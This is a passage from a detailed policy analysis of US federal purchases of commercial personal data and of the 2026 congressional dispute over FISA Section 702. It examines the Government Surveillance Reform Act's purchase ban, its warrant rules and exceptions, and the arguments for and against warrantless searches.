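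Earlier in 2023, the same inspector general reported a similar lapse with cell-site simulators, devices that imitate a phone tower to locate nearby phones. According to Nextgov/FCW's *Watchdog* (2023), ICE's investigators used them in 2020 and 2021 without an approved assessment, even though the Privacy Office had told them to submit a new one. ICE got the new assessment approved in January 2022. The department accepted all six of that audit's recommendations.

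A more recent review shows that auditors can have trouble getting information. In September 2026, the Government Accountability Office, which audits agencies for Congress, reported on data safeguards at six agencies that had given access to DOGE, the Trump administration's cost-cutting team. The review covered the government's own records, not purchased data. DiMolfetta (2026), in *Agencies withheld records needed to verify DOGE data safeguards, GAO says*, reports that the auditors could not establish how much access DOGE had or whether it had followed security rules. Two of the agencies disputed the auditors' authority to investigate.

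### The intelligence agencies' own policy

The intelligence agencies have more detailed rules for purchased data than any of these statutes provide. ODNI issued common rules in May 2024 and replaced them within months with a formal policy, the *Intelligence Community Policy Framework for Commercially Available Information* (2024). The framework's strictest provisions cover "sensitive" data, which includes purchased datasets with a substantial volume of identifiable information about Americans. Data with less of this information also counts as sensitive if it concerns matters such as health, religion or finances, or reveals people's patterns of life.

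The policy addresses two of the arguments that agencies could use to avoid the Privacy Act. It applies whether an agency takes a copy of the data or buys a license to view data that stays with the vendor. It also treats long-term location data from an American's phone as identifiable if analysts could connect it to a person using other information.

Before getting sensitive data, an agency must check that it has a valid need and legal authority, try to find out where the data came from, and consider whether it could meet the need while hiding or filtering information about Americans. It must then decide whether the data's value "likely outweighs" the risks it cannot reduce. The agency head, or a senior official delegated to decide, must approve the purchase. In an emergency, the agency can do all of this afterward.

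The agency does not need a judge's approval or any suspicion about the people in the data. The policy lists protections for searches, such as requiring a senior official to approve any search intended to find information about a known American, but each agency has to adopt only "one or more" suitable measures. An agency could restrict which employees can log in and still let them look up Americans without asking a superior. Just Security's *Assessing the Intelligence Community’s Policy Framework for Commercially Available Information* notes that the agencies also decide for themselves which data counts as sensitive.

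The policy binds only the intelligence agencies and the intelligence offices of other departments. ODNI sent it to the FBI's intelligence branch, the Drug Enforcement Administration's intelligence chief and the intelligence office at DHS headquarters. ICE, CBP and the Secret Service, the three agencies in the 2023 audit, are not among the recipients. An intelligence office that gets data partly for its department's other work, such as law enforcement, has to follow the policy only as far as practicable.

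The policy appears to have remained in force through the fall of 2026. It requires a public report every two years, and the government's *Commercially Available Information* page lists the first one, declassified on 15 September. But ODNI's *Policies* page, which still lists the policy, carries a notice that intelligence policies are "under review for compliance with Executive direction". Some of the military's rules for applying the policy are also temporary. For example, a Department of the Air Force memorandum for the Space Force (2026) expires after a year unless a permanent rule replaces it sooner.

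An internal policy can improve how agencies behave because it gives employees rules to follow and creates records that inspectors can check. But people whose data an agency misuses generally cannot sue to enforce the policy, and the director of national intelligence can weaken or cancel it without a vote in Congress. *H.R. 5167*, a U.S. House bill, proposed putting some oversight into law, including audits of spending on commercial data and quarterly briefings on purchases.

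## How a purchase ban and warrant requirement would work

The Government Surveillance Reform Act (GSRA), which the attorneys general mention with approval, contains detailed versions of their first two demands. *The Government Surveillance Reform Act of 2026*, a one-page summary from Rep. Zoe Lofgren's office, describes the first as a ban on buying Americans' data from brokers "without a warrant". Under the bill itself, however, a federal law enforcement agency could not buy most personal data even with a warrant. It would have to demand the data from the company that holds it, and the legal process required would depend on the type of data.

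### What agencies could no longer buy

The ban, in section 201 of the bill, would apply to federal law enforcement agencies. The bill defines such an agency only as "a law enforcement agency of a department or agency of the United States". That clearly includes the FBI, ICE and the Secret Service. It could be disputed whether the definition also covers bodies such as the Securities and Exchange Commission, which bought airline records but can bring only civil cases.

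Personal data means any data or identifier that someone could reasonably link to a person, or to a device belonging to a person or household. It includes anonymized data that could be linked in this way when combined with other data. The advertising ID of the woman with the weather app would count even if nobody had attached her name to it. "Derived data" would also count, so if a vendor used AI to infer from her movements that she was probably ill, ICE could not buy that inference in place of the records behind it. The definition excludes government records, such as property deeds, and widely distributed media, such as newspaper articles.

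The ban would protect anyone who appears to have been in the United States when the data was created, as well as citizens and permanent residents abroad. That includes undocumented immigrants, whom the Privacy Act leaves out. The bill goes further than the attorneys general, who ask only for the protection of "Americans" in their letter.

The ban covers data bought from any company or other organization, not only data brokers, so the FBI could not avoid it by buying directly from a weather app. It does not cover individuals acting on their own behalf, so the FBI could still pay an informant for information.

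An agency obtains data "in exchange for anything of value" if it pays a license or access fee, even if it never gets its own copy. The phrase also covers data that comes with a paid service, as when a contractor runs searches and sends the results to agents. It does not cover data that a company gives away. If a vendor offered a free trial in the hope of a contract, a court would have to decide whether the agency had given anything of value in return.

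### The exceptions

Four of the six exceptions are narrow. Agencies could pay whistleblowers under reward programs that Congress has set up, and could reimburse companies for the cost of answering legal demands. They could also buy data about their own employees and job applicants for employment purposes, and data for a background check if the person had agreed in writing.

A fifth exception covers data that people voluntarily made public, such as open social media posts. The seller would have to state, under penalty of perjury, that the data was public and lawfully obtained. If the data had passed through other companies, the agency would need similar sworn statements from them. Penlink could probably make such a statement about posts it had collected itself, but might struggle if it had bought them from others. The exception does not cover location data or biometric data such as faceprints.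 For example, an agency could not buy route maps that a runner had posted online, although an agent could still look at them.

The sixth exception, which matters most for phone data, would let an agency buy a large compilation that mixed protected people's data with other people's if it had no reasonable way to leave the protected people out. The agency would have to do everything reasonable to delete their data before using the rest, and design every search to exclude them. If their records appeared anyway, nobody could review them and the agency would have to destroy them at once. A drug investigator could therefore buy records of phones in Colombia but could not use the same product to look up phones in Texas.

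These safeguards rely heavily on the agencies to police themselves. The US Attorney General would write the procedures and review them every three years, and each agency would audit its own compliance. Self-policing has a poor record here, since ICE, CBP and the Secret Service all bought location data without the privacy assessments the law already required.

### Sharing, searching and using the data

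A purchase ban would achieve little if an agency could have another part of government buy the data. Section 201 therefore prohibits federal law enforcement from receiving or searching data that any other government body, including a local police department, obtained in a way the ban forbids to federal agencies. This applies even if the federal agency did not ask for the purchase. The agency would need a formal assurance about where the data came from, and if it later learned that the data had been obtained in a forbidden way, it would have to stop using the data and destroy it. The sheriff's office in Goliad County could still use Webloc to find phones near a store, but it could not give the list to Homeland Security Investigations.

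The bill also limits searches. Federal officers could not search personal data for records about particular protected people unless one of three conditions applied:

- A court order would let the agency compel a company to produce the same data.
- The search was meant to help someone whose life or safety was in danger.
- The people concerned had consented.

The safety exception would cover only searches that concern the person in danger, so agents could look for a kidnapped child's phone but apparently not for the kidnapper's.

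The search rule refers to personal data in general rather than purchased data specifically, so it could be read to stop an FBI agent from looking up a suspect in some of the bureau's own files without a court order. The rule sits among provisions on purchased compilations, which suggests that the sponsors did not intend this, but Congress would do well to clarify the wording.

The word "particular" creates a second problem. An agency that bought a location database before the ban took effect could argue that a search for every phone near a robbery is not a search for anyone in particular. The stricter rule, which requires searches to exclude protected people, applies only to compilations that an agency buys under the sixth exception. Section 201 also does not clearly order agencies to delete data they bought earlier.

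If an agency broke the ban, neither it nor anyone acting for it could use the data, or evidence derived from it, in an investigation, trial or hearing. The bill includes no good-faith exception like the one under which Timothy Carpenter lost his case. The bill also covers hearings before federal agencies, which would include deportation hearings. The Supreme Court decided in 1984 that the ordinary rule against unlawfully obtained evidence generally does not apply to deportation hearings. But people could benefit only if they discovered the purchase, and section 201 does not require the government to tell them about it.

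### Intelligence agencies

Section 404 sets separate rules for the intelligence agencies. They could not "acquire" a dataset that included data about people in the United States or Americans abroad, whether or not they paid for it. The section is stricter than section 201 in that respect but looser in others. In an emergency, an intelligence agency could acquire data to prevent an imminent death or serious injury to anyone, if it informed the congressional intelligence committees within 14 days. It could also acquire data that it reasonably believed people had made public, without sworn statements from the companies that supplied it. Section 404 has no separate bar on location or biometric data.

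Another exception covers certain phone, bank or credit records that the government can demand with a national security letter, without a judge's approval. If a foreign company held such records and the government could not feasibly compel it to hand them over, an intelligence agency could buy them under the same limits.

As with law enforcement, the hardest cases would involve datasets that mix protected people's records with others. The Defense Intelligence Agency could acquire worldwide phone location data if it could not separate out the protected people's records beforehand, but it would have to do all it reasonably could to remove them before analysts used the data. Records from phones in the United States should be fairly easy to remove because the coordinates show where the phones are. The records of an American living in Berlin would be much harder to remove, because the agency might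 have to identify the phone's owner before it knew to delete them. The bill lets agencies acquire some personal data solely to help them comply with such limits.

The director of national intelligence would have to report each year on datasets containing significant information about protected people, and publish the unclassified part of the report. The FBI would have to obey both sections, because it is both a law enforcement agency and part of the intelligence community. Some federal buyers might fall under neither. For example, the Army Space and Missile Defense Command bought Tangles and Webloc. The sections would cover such a purchase only if the unit making it counted as part of Army intelligence or as a law enforcement agency, while the attorneys general's ban would cover every such buyer.

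### When investigators would need a warrant

If Congress banned only purchases, agencies could subpoena the data from brokers instead. Section 601 would require a warrant to compel an online service to hand over location information, web browsing records or search queries. Search queries include what people ask chatbots and what the chatbots answer. Section 604 would extend these rules beyond communications companies to other interactive online services, which probably include most phone apps.

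Section 608 covers companies that are not online services, including many data brokers. Investigators would need a court order to get data from a broker whenever they would need one to get comparable customer records from an online service, and on the same terms. Location records would therefore require a warrant, while a subpoena could still be enough for a customer's name and address. The sponsors' phrase "without a warrant" is accurate for the most sensitive data but not for all the data agencies could no longer buy.

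The heading of section 608 refers to data brokers, but the text covers any organization that is not an online service. Banks and airlines now hand over many customer records in response to a subpoena. Read literally, the section could require a court order for those records, because investigators need one to get similar records from an email company. A judge could often issue that order on less than probable cause, but the requirement would still be a major change for fraud investigations. The sponsors' summary does not mention this change.

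Section 701 would require federal officers to get a warrant for data that a private car generates or stores, such as navigation history and camera images. The rule would apply wherever the data is kept, including on a manufacturer's computers. The driver could consent instead, provided no passenger aged 14 or over objected, but agreeing to the manufacturer's privacy policy would not count as consent. In an emergency, officers could get the data first and apply for a warrant within 48 hours.

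License plate readers are a possible gap. These cameras record where and when a car passed, but section 701 excludes data collected from outside the car for traffic enforcement, policing or tolls. The scans may not count as location information either, because section 601 defines that as information calculated from a radio signal. Agencies generally still could not buy the scans, because they would be personal data. A vendor would have a weak argument that the exception for data made public voluntarily applies, since drivers are legally required to display their plates.

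### An ICE officer and one address

Suppose an ICE officer is looking for a man who overstayed his visa and thinks the man sleeps at a certain house in Tucson. The officer wants to use a Webloc-style license to list the phones in the house overnight and see where they go during the day. Currently, ICE can buy the license and the officer can run the search without asking a judge.

The GSRA would forbid the purchase because ICE is a federal law enforcement agency, the license fee is something of value, and the advertising IDs can be linked to the phones' owners. The owners' citizenship makes no difference. ICE might argue that the product falls under the exception for mixed compilations because it includes phones all over the world. But the vendor could probably filter out phones in the United States, in which case the exception would not apply. Even if it did apply, the officer could not search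 for phones in a Tucson house, because every search has to be designed to exclude people in the United States.

The officer could ask the local police to run the search with their own license, but ICE could not receive the results. The officer's only other option for getting the data would be to demand it from the company, which would require a warrant. The officer would probably not get one, because investigators normally use search warrants to look for evidence of a crime, and overstaying a visa is a civil violation. The bill might affect civil immigration enforcement more than criminal investigations, because ICE would often have no legal process to replace the purchase. ICE would have to find the man another way, such as by checking government records or watching the house.

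If the officer were instead investigating a shooting at the house, he or she could more realistically get a warrant. It would still cover data on every phone nearby, including those of neighbors who had nothing to do with the crime. *Chatrie* left the lower courts to decide when such a warrant is specific enough, and some judges might refuse to issue one.

### How the bill differs from the letter

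The New Mexico Department of Justice letter states the two demands in a few lines and lists no exceptions, so some of the differences below may exist only because the letter is short.

| Issue | Letter | GSRA |
|---|---|---|
| Who could not buy data | The federal government | Federal law enforcement and intelligence agencies |
| Data covered | Sensitive data, geolocation and browsing history | Almost any data linkable to a person |
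| People protected | Americans | People in the United States, and Americans abroad |
| Exceptions to the ban | None stated | Six for law enforcement, seven for intelligence agencies |
| Acquiring location, browsing or search records | Warrant for law enforcement | Warrant to compel a company to provide them |
| Searching data an agency already holds | Warrant for location, browsing and search records | Court order to look for particular people, with exceptions |
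| Using AI to identify someone | Warrant for law enforcement | No specific rule |

The GSRA does not require agencies to get a warrant before using AI to identify someone. The reform that the sponsors' summary calls "updating privacy protections for AI" concerns records of people's conversations with chatbots. It would protect chatbot users from the government but do little to restrict how agencies use AI themselves.

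The search rule might cover some of what worries the attorneys general. An agent who asks an AI assistant to identify a phone's owner is arguably looking for records about a particular person, even though the agent does not yet know the name. The rule is harder to apply to broad searches, which AI makes easier. An agent who asks which people in a dataset are likely to join a protest, for example, starts with no particular person in mind.

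The attorneys general's own AI clause, by contrast, is too broad. Taken literally, it would require federal police to get a warrant before using AI to identify a child in an abuse video or fraud victims in a seized customer list. Agents might be unable to get a warrant to identify an accident victim, because they would not be looking for evidence of a crime. Congress could avoid these results by adding exceptions for emergencies and consent, and limiting the clause to certain kinds of data, such as location records.

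### State and local police

State and local police could keep buying data, because section 901 doesn't change their powers to acquire records. Section 611 also keeps the older, weaker rules for their demands to communications companies. Their main new duty would be to publish a yearly report if they bought data that federal agents could not. It would give the amount spent, the types of data and an estimate of how many people the data covered. The bill ties this duty to interstate commerce and federal funding, probably because Congress has limited power to order state agencies to act. Section 201 sets no penalty for failing to report.

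The reports could still be useful, because annual figures would show how common such purchases are. But police in the signers' states could keep buying location data unless those states passed their own limits.

### The Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act

The GSRA's purchase ban takes its title from an earlier bill, the Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act. Free Press Action's *Support the Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act* (2023) gives supporters' basic argument, that the existing statutes predate today's apps and data brokers. Warren Davidson introduced the House version, H.R. 4639, in July 2023 with four Democratic and three Republican cosponsors, according to ProPublica's *H.R.4639*. The Senate sponsors were Wyden and Rand Paul, according to Reason's *Biden Opposes Bill*. Paul later received the attorneys general's letter.

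The bill reached the House floor because of a dispute about renewing Section 702. The Hill reported that a group of Republicans had briefly blocked a vote on the renewal, and that the vote on Davidson's bill followed negotiations with them. On 17 April 2024 the House passed the bill by 219 votes to 199, with one member voting present. Common Dreams counted 123 Republicans and 96 Democrats in favor. The Senate received the bill the next day but never passed it, and it expired when that Congress ended.

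Earlier that day, the House rejected an amendment by Nick LaLota, a New York Republican, by a wider margin of 246 to 176, according to the House Democratic Whip's *H.R. 4639* (2024). The amendment would have let agencies keep buying any information they could obtain without a warrant. The milder ban described in the press releases from California, Illinois and Maryland would have much the same limit, so it is close to what the House rejected as too weak.

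The House accepted an amendment from Clay Higgins, a Louisiana Republican, that clarified exceptions for public posts, public records, background checks and license plate readers. The GSRA includes versions of the first three but does not mention plate readers by name.

Several bills revived the idea in 2026 as part of Congress's fight over Section 702. The Washington Times (2026) reported in May that the SAFE Act, from Republican Mike Lee and Democrat Richard Durbin, would also close the data broker loophole. The newspaper described the Protect Liberty Act, from Arizona Republican Andy Biggs, as its House companion. In April, Biggs offered a version of his bill as a replacement for another House bill. That version, the House Rules Committee's *Amendment to H.R. 8035* (2026), has a title on records held by data brokers, including rules on intermediary companies and on demands to online services.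 The GSRA is broader than the SAFE Act, adding warrant requirements for location data, browsing history, chatbot records and car data, so opponents have more to object to.

### The arguments over a ban

The Biden administration opposed the 2024 bill. The Office of Management and Budget's *Statement of Administration Policy* (2024) called the bill's exceptions "narrow" and "unworkable". It also argued that foreign adversaries and private companies could still obtain the same data, so the bill would weaken national security without giving Americans any more privacy. The fuller copy among President Biden's papers described commercial data as critical to "scores of vital missions".

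The administration was wrong that a ban on government purchases would bring no privacy benefit. The data would remain on sale, and a ban would not protect people from stalkers, insurers or foreign spies, but it would stop the government from buying the data, and the government can arrest, prosecute and deport people, which private buyers cannot do. Jerrold Nadler, a New York Democrat who cosponsored the bill, told the House that it was troubling for anyone to have Americans' private information, but that everyone should be troubled that the government could get it without a warrant.

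A week after the House vote, Congress dealt with part of the foreign threat in the Protecting Americans' Data from Foreign Adversaries Act, which prohibits brokers from supplying Americans' sensitive data to certain countries and entities they own. A foreign agency might still get the data through a buyer that hides its connections. That risk is a good reason to regulate brokers as well, as the attorneys general propose in their fifth demand, but a weak reason to let federal agencies keep buying.

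Police groups made a different argument in the National Association of Police Organizations' *Law Enforcement Statement on House Passage* (2024), warning that the bill would delay or prevent efforts to help victims, solve crimes, uncover drug networks and stop mass violence. They described the data as lawful and readily available to the public, but some vendors refuse to sell certain surveillance products to private buyers. Representative Greg Murphy, a North Carolina Republican who voted against the bill, argued in his office's *Murphy Statement on Fourth Amendment Is Not for Sale Act* (2024) that it would severely hinder efforts to stop threats before they materialized.

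Supporters answer that investigators could still use warrants and other legal process. That answer is more convincing when police have a suspect than when they have only a place and a time, because in the second case they may lack probable cause until they have seen the data. The FBI similarly argues that requiring a warrant to search Section 702 data for Americans would amount to a ban in practice, according to The Washington Times, because its applications would either fall short of the legal standard or take too long to prepare. If the same is true of purchased location data, the FBI would lose some leads entirely under the GSRA.

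Supporters of a ban think police should have evidence against a person before examining that person's movements. Opponents think a quick look at many people's data is an acceptable way to find a suspect. AI makes this disagreement more important because it lets an agency look at far more people for the same money.

The GSRA may also be too rigid in emergencies. Section 404 lets intelligence agencies acquire data to prevent an imminent death, but section 201 has no such exception for police purchases. A company could give the FBI data for free, but the search rule would still apply to what agents did with it. An exception for imminent threats, with a judge's review within 48 hours as in the rules for cars, would address much of the police groups' complaint about mass violence with little loss of privacy.

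Supporters also question how reliable the purchased data is. Alex Marthews of Restore the Fourth, a civil liberties group, said in the announcement from Rep. Zoe Lofgren's office that the GSRA would make Americans much less likely to be harassed or prosecuted because of poor-quality broker data. The American Civil Liberties Union also endorsed the bill, as did Americans for Prosperity, a conservative group that usually campaigns for lower taxes and less regulation.

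Neither side has published good evidence on how useful the purchases are. The police groups gave no figures in their statement, and Patel gave senators no examples. Isolated results, such as the Tucson police's success and the Internal Revenue Service's failure, do not show how often the searches help.

ICE may have better evidence. If it stopped using commercial location data in late 2023, as it said, its investigators worked without the data for well over a year before it bought Webloc licenses in September 2025. Comparing similar cases from before, during and after that period could suggest how many arrests depended on the data and how often a warrant or subpoena would have worked instead. ICE does not appear to have published such a comparison, and Congress could ask for one before deciding on a ban.

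## Foreign intelligence surveillance and the 2026 fight over Section 702

The attorneys general devote only one line to their third demand, that intelligence agencies should be unable to "exploit foreign surveillance loopholes" for surveillance at home. The letter from the New Mexico Department of Justice does not specify the loopholes, and the California Attorney General refers only to "foreign intelligence laws". The attorneys general almost certainly meant Section 702 of FISA, because they cite several earlier bills that would have restricted it.

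### How Section 702 works

Under most of FISA, the government has to show a judge probable cause to believe that each target is a foreign power or its agent. Under Section 702, a judge approves the agencies' rules once a year, and the agencies choose the targets themselves.

Each year the US Attorney General and the director of national intelligence send certifications to the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which works mostly in secret. The certifications describe the kinds of intelligence the agencies want. The court has approved certifications on foreign governments, terrorism, weapons of mass destruction and, since April 2025, the drug trade, according to ODNI's *Annual Statistical Transparency Report* (2026). The agencies also submit rules for choosing targets, protecting information about Americans and searching what they collect. A judge on the court checks whether the certifications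 and rules comply with the statute and the Fourth Amendment.

If analysts at the NSA suspect a trader in Istanbul of buying missile parts, they must record why they believe he is a foreigner outside the United States and why they believe his email account is likely to yield foreign intelligence. The government can then order the US company that runs the account to hand over his messages. A 2024 law, the Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act (RISAA), expanded the range of companies that must help. Goitein (2026), of the Brennan Center for Justice, a law institute that wants tighter limits on surveillance, called the new range "dizzying" in January 2026 testimony.

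ODNI estimates that there were 349,823 Section 702 targets in 2025, a fifth more than the year before. There were only 606 targets under the parts of FISA that require probable cause.

If a saleswoman in Ohio emails the trader about an order for pumps, the NSA receives her message even though she is neither a target nor suspected of anything. This is called incidental collection. The law forbids agencies to target a foreigner as a way of spying on an American, but it lets them keep and search messages like hers under court-approved rules.

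The dispute in Congress is mainly about those searches. An FBI agent can type the saleswoman's email address into the bureau's Section 702 database and read any messages that come up, without asking a judge. Critics call this a backdoor search, because the agent would need a judge's approval to collect her messages directly. However, the agent must have specific facts suggesting that the search will find foreign intelligence, and since RISAA the FBI generally cannot search only for evidence of a crime. The bureau also receives data on only about 3 percent of targets, those relevant to its full national security investigations.

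### How many searches the FBI makes

The FBI counts the terms, such as names and email addresses, that its staff use to search for Americans. The Record's *New data shows increase in FBI searches of Americans' data last year* (2026) gives these totals, each for the 12 months ending in November:

| Year | Search terms |
|---|---|
| 2021 | 2,964,643 |
| 2022 | 119,383 |
| 2023 | 57,094 |
| 2024 | 5,518 |
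| 2025 | 7,413 |

ODNI calls the latest increase slight, though it is about 34 percent. One reason for the earlier fall is that the FBI stopped including Section 702 data in searches by default, so agents had to opt in.

The totals do not show how many Americans the FBI searched for. One person with two email addresses and a phone number could account for three terms, but each term counts once even if agents search for it every day. If an agent runs 50 terms together and only one belongs to an American, the FBI still counts all 50. The NSA, the CIA and the National Counterterrorism Center also make such searches, and reported another 7,724 terms for 2025.

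A more serious problem is that the FBI left some searches out of its count. Just Security's *The Truth Behind Section 702 Query Statistics*, an article by advocates of a warrant requirement, explains how. An agent looking at the Istanbul trader's messages could use a filter to pick the saleswoman from a list of his contacts and read what she had written. The FBI did not treat this as a search for an American, so it did not count it or apply RISAA's safeguards. The Justice Department learned of the filter in August 2024, but it stayed available until early 2025. The department has said it lacks the past data to check whether those searches followed the rules.

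The problem may have continued. On 17 March 2026, a judge on the surveillance court renewed the program's procedures but raised concerns about filtering tools at the FBI, the NSA and other agencies, according to Nextgov's *Judge renews procedures for 702 surveillance program that could soon lapse* (2026). The Brennan Center, citing press reports, says the FBI had been using a second tool similar to the one it shut down. The government has not published the ruling.

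Untracked searches would have to number in the millions to cancel out the decline since 2021. But about 50,000 a year would erase the apparent improvement between 2023 and 2024, which supporters of the program credit to RISAA.

### Arguments over a warrant

The government's main argument is that agents often need to search before they know enough to get a warrant. Searches for Americans are often the first step in assessing a threat, when agencies "may not have probable cause", according to an ODNI statement quoted in the Congressional Research Service's *United States v. Hasbajrami and the Warrant Requirement* (2026). If the FBI finds a Chicago phone number in a terrorist's contacts, for example, the number could belong to an accomplice, a cousin or an intended victim, and a quick search might show which. ODNI adds that finding nothing can also help clear someone whose name and travel resemble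 a suspect's.

Supporters also say existing oversight works. ODNI's *Section 702 By the Numbers* (2026) puts the FBI's compliance rate at 98.9 percent, and the DOJ Office of the Inspector General (2025) found that the bureau had reduced the number of searches that broke the rules. But the compliance rate does not cover the filter searches, because nobody audited them.

The government often cites the value of Section 702 as a whole. More than 60 percent of the President's Daily Brief, the president's main intelligence summary, relies on the program, according to a government figure in *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026), by the anoni.net community. But most of that value could come from reading foreigners' messages, which the government could still do if searches about Americans required a warrant.

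The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent federal agency, concluded in 2023 that Section 702 makes the United States safer, but that the government had not shown searches for Americans to be nearly as valuable as the program overall, according to IAPP's *PCLOB report further divides FISA Section 702 reauthorization talks*. The FBI made close to 5 million such searches from 2019 to 2022. The government could not identify any criminal prosecution that arose from one, according to passages of the report collected by the Brennan Center. Prosecutions are a narrow test, since a search could also stop a cyberattack or rule out a suspect, but the board found little evidence of value overall.

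The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (PCLOB) was split over Section 702, and its majority wanted a court to approve searches for Americans before agents could see the results (Marquis, 2023, *PCLOB's Split on FISA Section 702, Explained*). In April 2026, the board's staff issued a new report that backed the program. The board had only one member by then, according to Nextgov's *Single-member surveillance watchdog backs 702 powers, raising independence questions* (2026), so the report carries less weight as an independent judgment.

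Advocates of a warrant argue that the FBI's internal approvals have failed before. Agents improperly searched for protesters, journalists, campaign donors and members of Congress. Just Security also argues that the lower search counts make a warrant rule more practical. Most proposals would let the FBI first check whether an American had been in contact with a target and then apply for a warrant. Only 28 percent of the searches in 2025 returned anything, so at most about 2,100 would have needed a warrant, or roughly six a day.

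That calculation relies on the same incomplete counts that the article tells Congress not to trust. It also does not answer the government's main objection, which is that the FBI would lose any search for which it lacked probable cause, even if a court had time for six applications a day. How serious that loss would be depends on how often early searches reveal real threats, and the government has published little evidence of that.

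### The *Hasbajrami* rulings

The two sides also disagree about whether the Constitution already requires a warrant. *Section 702*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, argues that the government can read information it already lawfully holds without a warrant. It compares these searches to investigators in a tax fraud case getting a suspect's returns from the Internal Revenue Service. The comparison also supports the other side, because Congress requires investigators of most other crimes to get a judge's order before seeing a person's tax returns.

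The surveillance court has repeatedly accepted the government's view. The main ruling against that view came in the case of Agron Hasbajrami, a permanent US resident. In September 2011 agents arrested him as he tried to board a flight to Turkey on his way to Pakistan. He pleaded guilty to attempting to support terrorists and received a 15-year sentence. The government revealed only afterward that some of its evidence came from information collected under Section 702. The trial judge let him withdraw his plea but refused to exclude the evidence, and he pleaded guilty again while keeping his right to appeal.

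In 2019 a federal appeals court in New York held that the government had not needed a warrant to collect a defendant's emails with foreigners abroad. But it treated a later search of the stored messages as a separate event that also had to be reasonable under the Fourth Amendment. Otherwise, the court reasoned, agents could search a vast collection for information about an American without reason to suspect that person of a crime. It sent the case back because it did not know enough about the searches to decide whether they were reasonable.

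In February 2025 the trial court became the first federal court to hold that such searches generally require a warrant. The government relied on an exception for foreign intelligence. The judge accepted that the searches served national security but found that the exception did not apply, because agents had searched over many months and the government had not explained how getting a warrant would have hindered them. The judge still denied Hasbajrami's request to exclude the evidence, relying on the good-faith exception. His second appeal was pending in late March 2026.

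Even if he wins, the surveillance court could keep approving warrantless searches, according to the Congressional Research Service. Trial courts under the New York appeals court could then exclude evidence from those searches. The effect would be limited, since the FBI also uses the searches for leads that never reach a trial.

The reasoning could also matter for purchased data. *Chatrie* concerned location data that police had demanded from a company, whereas *Hasbajrami* concerns searches of data the government already has. If an agent looked up a person's movements in a purchased database, that person could argue that the lookup needed a warrant even if the purchase did not.

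### The GSRA's warrant rule

The GSRA would require a judge's approval, based on probable cause, before officials could see an American's communications collected under Section 702. The bill has exceptions for emergencies, consent and cybersecurity, which address some of the government's objections. If the FBI learned that a target was planning an attack that night with someone in Chicago, it could search for that person at once. A company under attack by foreign hackers could consent to a search for its own accounts. The cybersecurity exception would let analysts search for known malicious code to find victims they had not yet identified and so could not ask for consent.

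ODNI's figures give a rough idea of how many searches these exceptions would cover. Of the FBI's 7,413 search terms in 2025, the bureau used an estimated 786 mainly to protect the American concerned. Many of those searches might qualify for an exception. Another 3,934 concerned a target or subject of an FBI investigation. Agents might be able to get a warrant for some of those people, but the FBI can open an investigation on less than probable cause. The remaining 2,700 or so are harder to assess, partly because the FBI did not classify every search.

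A warrant rule would not protect the Istanbul trader. The agencies could still collect and read his messages, including any emails from the saleswoman that they came across while studying him. The rule would apply when an official searched the collected messages for information about her.

### Why purchased data became part of the fight

Reformers tied a purchase ban to Section 702 because Congress was under pressure to renew that law, and some wanted to use the GSRA to both renew it and ban purchases. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an AI policy advocacy group, called the GSRA "an apt reauthorization bill" because it would restrict backdoor searches and close other privacy loopholes. The Congressional Hispanic Caucus also asked for a renewal that limited both searches and purchases.

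Reformers also argued that data purchases and backdoor searches can substitute for each other. In their March letter, Demand Progress and its allies wrote that data purchases get around the 2015 changes to FISA that prohibited domestic bulk collection. The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights (2026) listed records of who communicates with whom among the data that agencies buy. If the FBI needed a warrant to look for such records in its Section 702 database, it might be able to buy some of them instead. The contents of emails would be much harder to buy because providers generally cannot sell them, so purchases could replace only part of what a backdoor search finds.

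### From the April deadline to the June lapse

President Trump wanted an 18-month renewal without changes, and The Record reported that Patel and CIA Director John Ratcliffe lobbied Republican senators for it. Reformers had reason to think they could win a warrant rule, because a similar amendment had failed by one vote in the House in 2024. Congress missed its 20 April deadline and settled for two short extensions, the first to 30 April, as Mondaq's *Congress again approaches deadline for extending FISA 702 authorities* noted, and the second to 12 June.

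The House renewal bill, H.R. 8035, had no warrant requirement. As introduced, it would have extended Section 702 without amending it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026). An attempt to renew the law failed in the Senate on 5 June.

Trump had also made Democrats harder to win over by choosing Bill Pulte, a housing finance official and loyal supporter, to lead ODNI temporarily. *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (Sledge, 2026) reported that Democratic support for renewal collapsed. In 2024, 147 House Democrats had voted for RISAA, according to the House Intelligence Committee Democrats (2026), so supporters of renewal could not easily succeed without Democratic votes. House leaders planned a vote on a last-minute extension, but *House to take up last-minute extension of key FISA spy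 power* (CBS News, 2026) warned that the uproar over Pulte could defeat the measure. Section 702 lapsed on 12 June. *A powerful spying ability will sunset on Friday* (DiMolfetta, 2026) attributed the impasse to disputes over both privacy and the future of ODNI.

The lapse did not stop the surveillance, because the law lets existing orders run until they expire and the surveillance court had approved another year of collection in March. Bloomberg Law's *Secretive Court Backs Extension of Spy Power as Law Lapse Looms* (2026) reported this on 10 April, so members of Congress knew before the first deadline that missing it would not end collection immediately. Companies must still obey existing orders, and the court can hold them in contempt if they refuse.

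The Brennan Center calculates that the court's approval will run out on 17 March 2027, which is now the more important date. Without a new law, the government would then generally need a separate court order, based on probable cause, for each target. It could not realistically get orders for anything close to 350,000 people. On 6 June the Republican senators Tom Cotton and Chuck Grassley asked the administration to look for other ways to collect the intelligence, and to draft an executive order if necessary. Surveillance under such an order might not be subject to the yearly court review that Section 702 requires.

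### The November push and the position in December

Democrats won control of both chambers of Congress in the November elections, which gave supporters of an unchanged renewal a reason to act before the new Congress met in January 2027. According to *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* (Baratta, 2026), Senator Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican, proposed adding the renewal to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defense bill that Congress almost always passes. Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, and Mark Warner, his Senate counterpart, also wanted a renewal before January. Himes predicted that the new Congress would pass "a very different 702". The director of national intelligence, the US Attorney General and the CIA's director wrote to Congress that delay would put American lives at risk.

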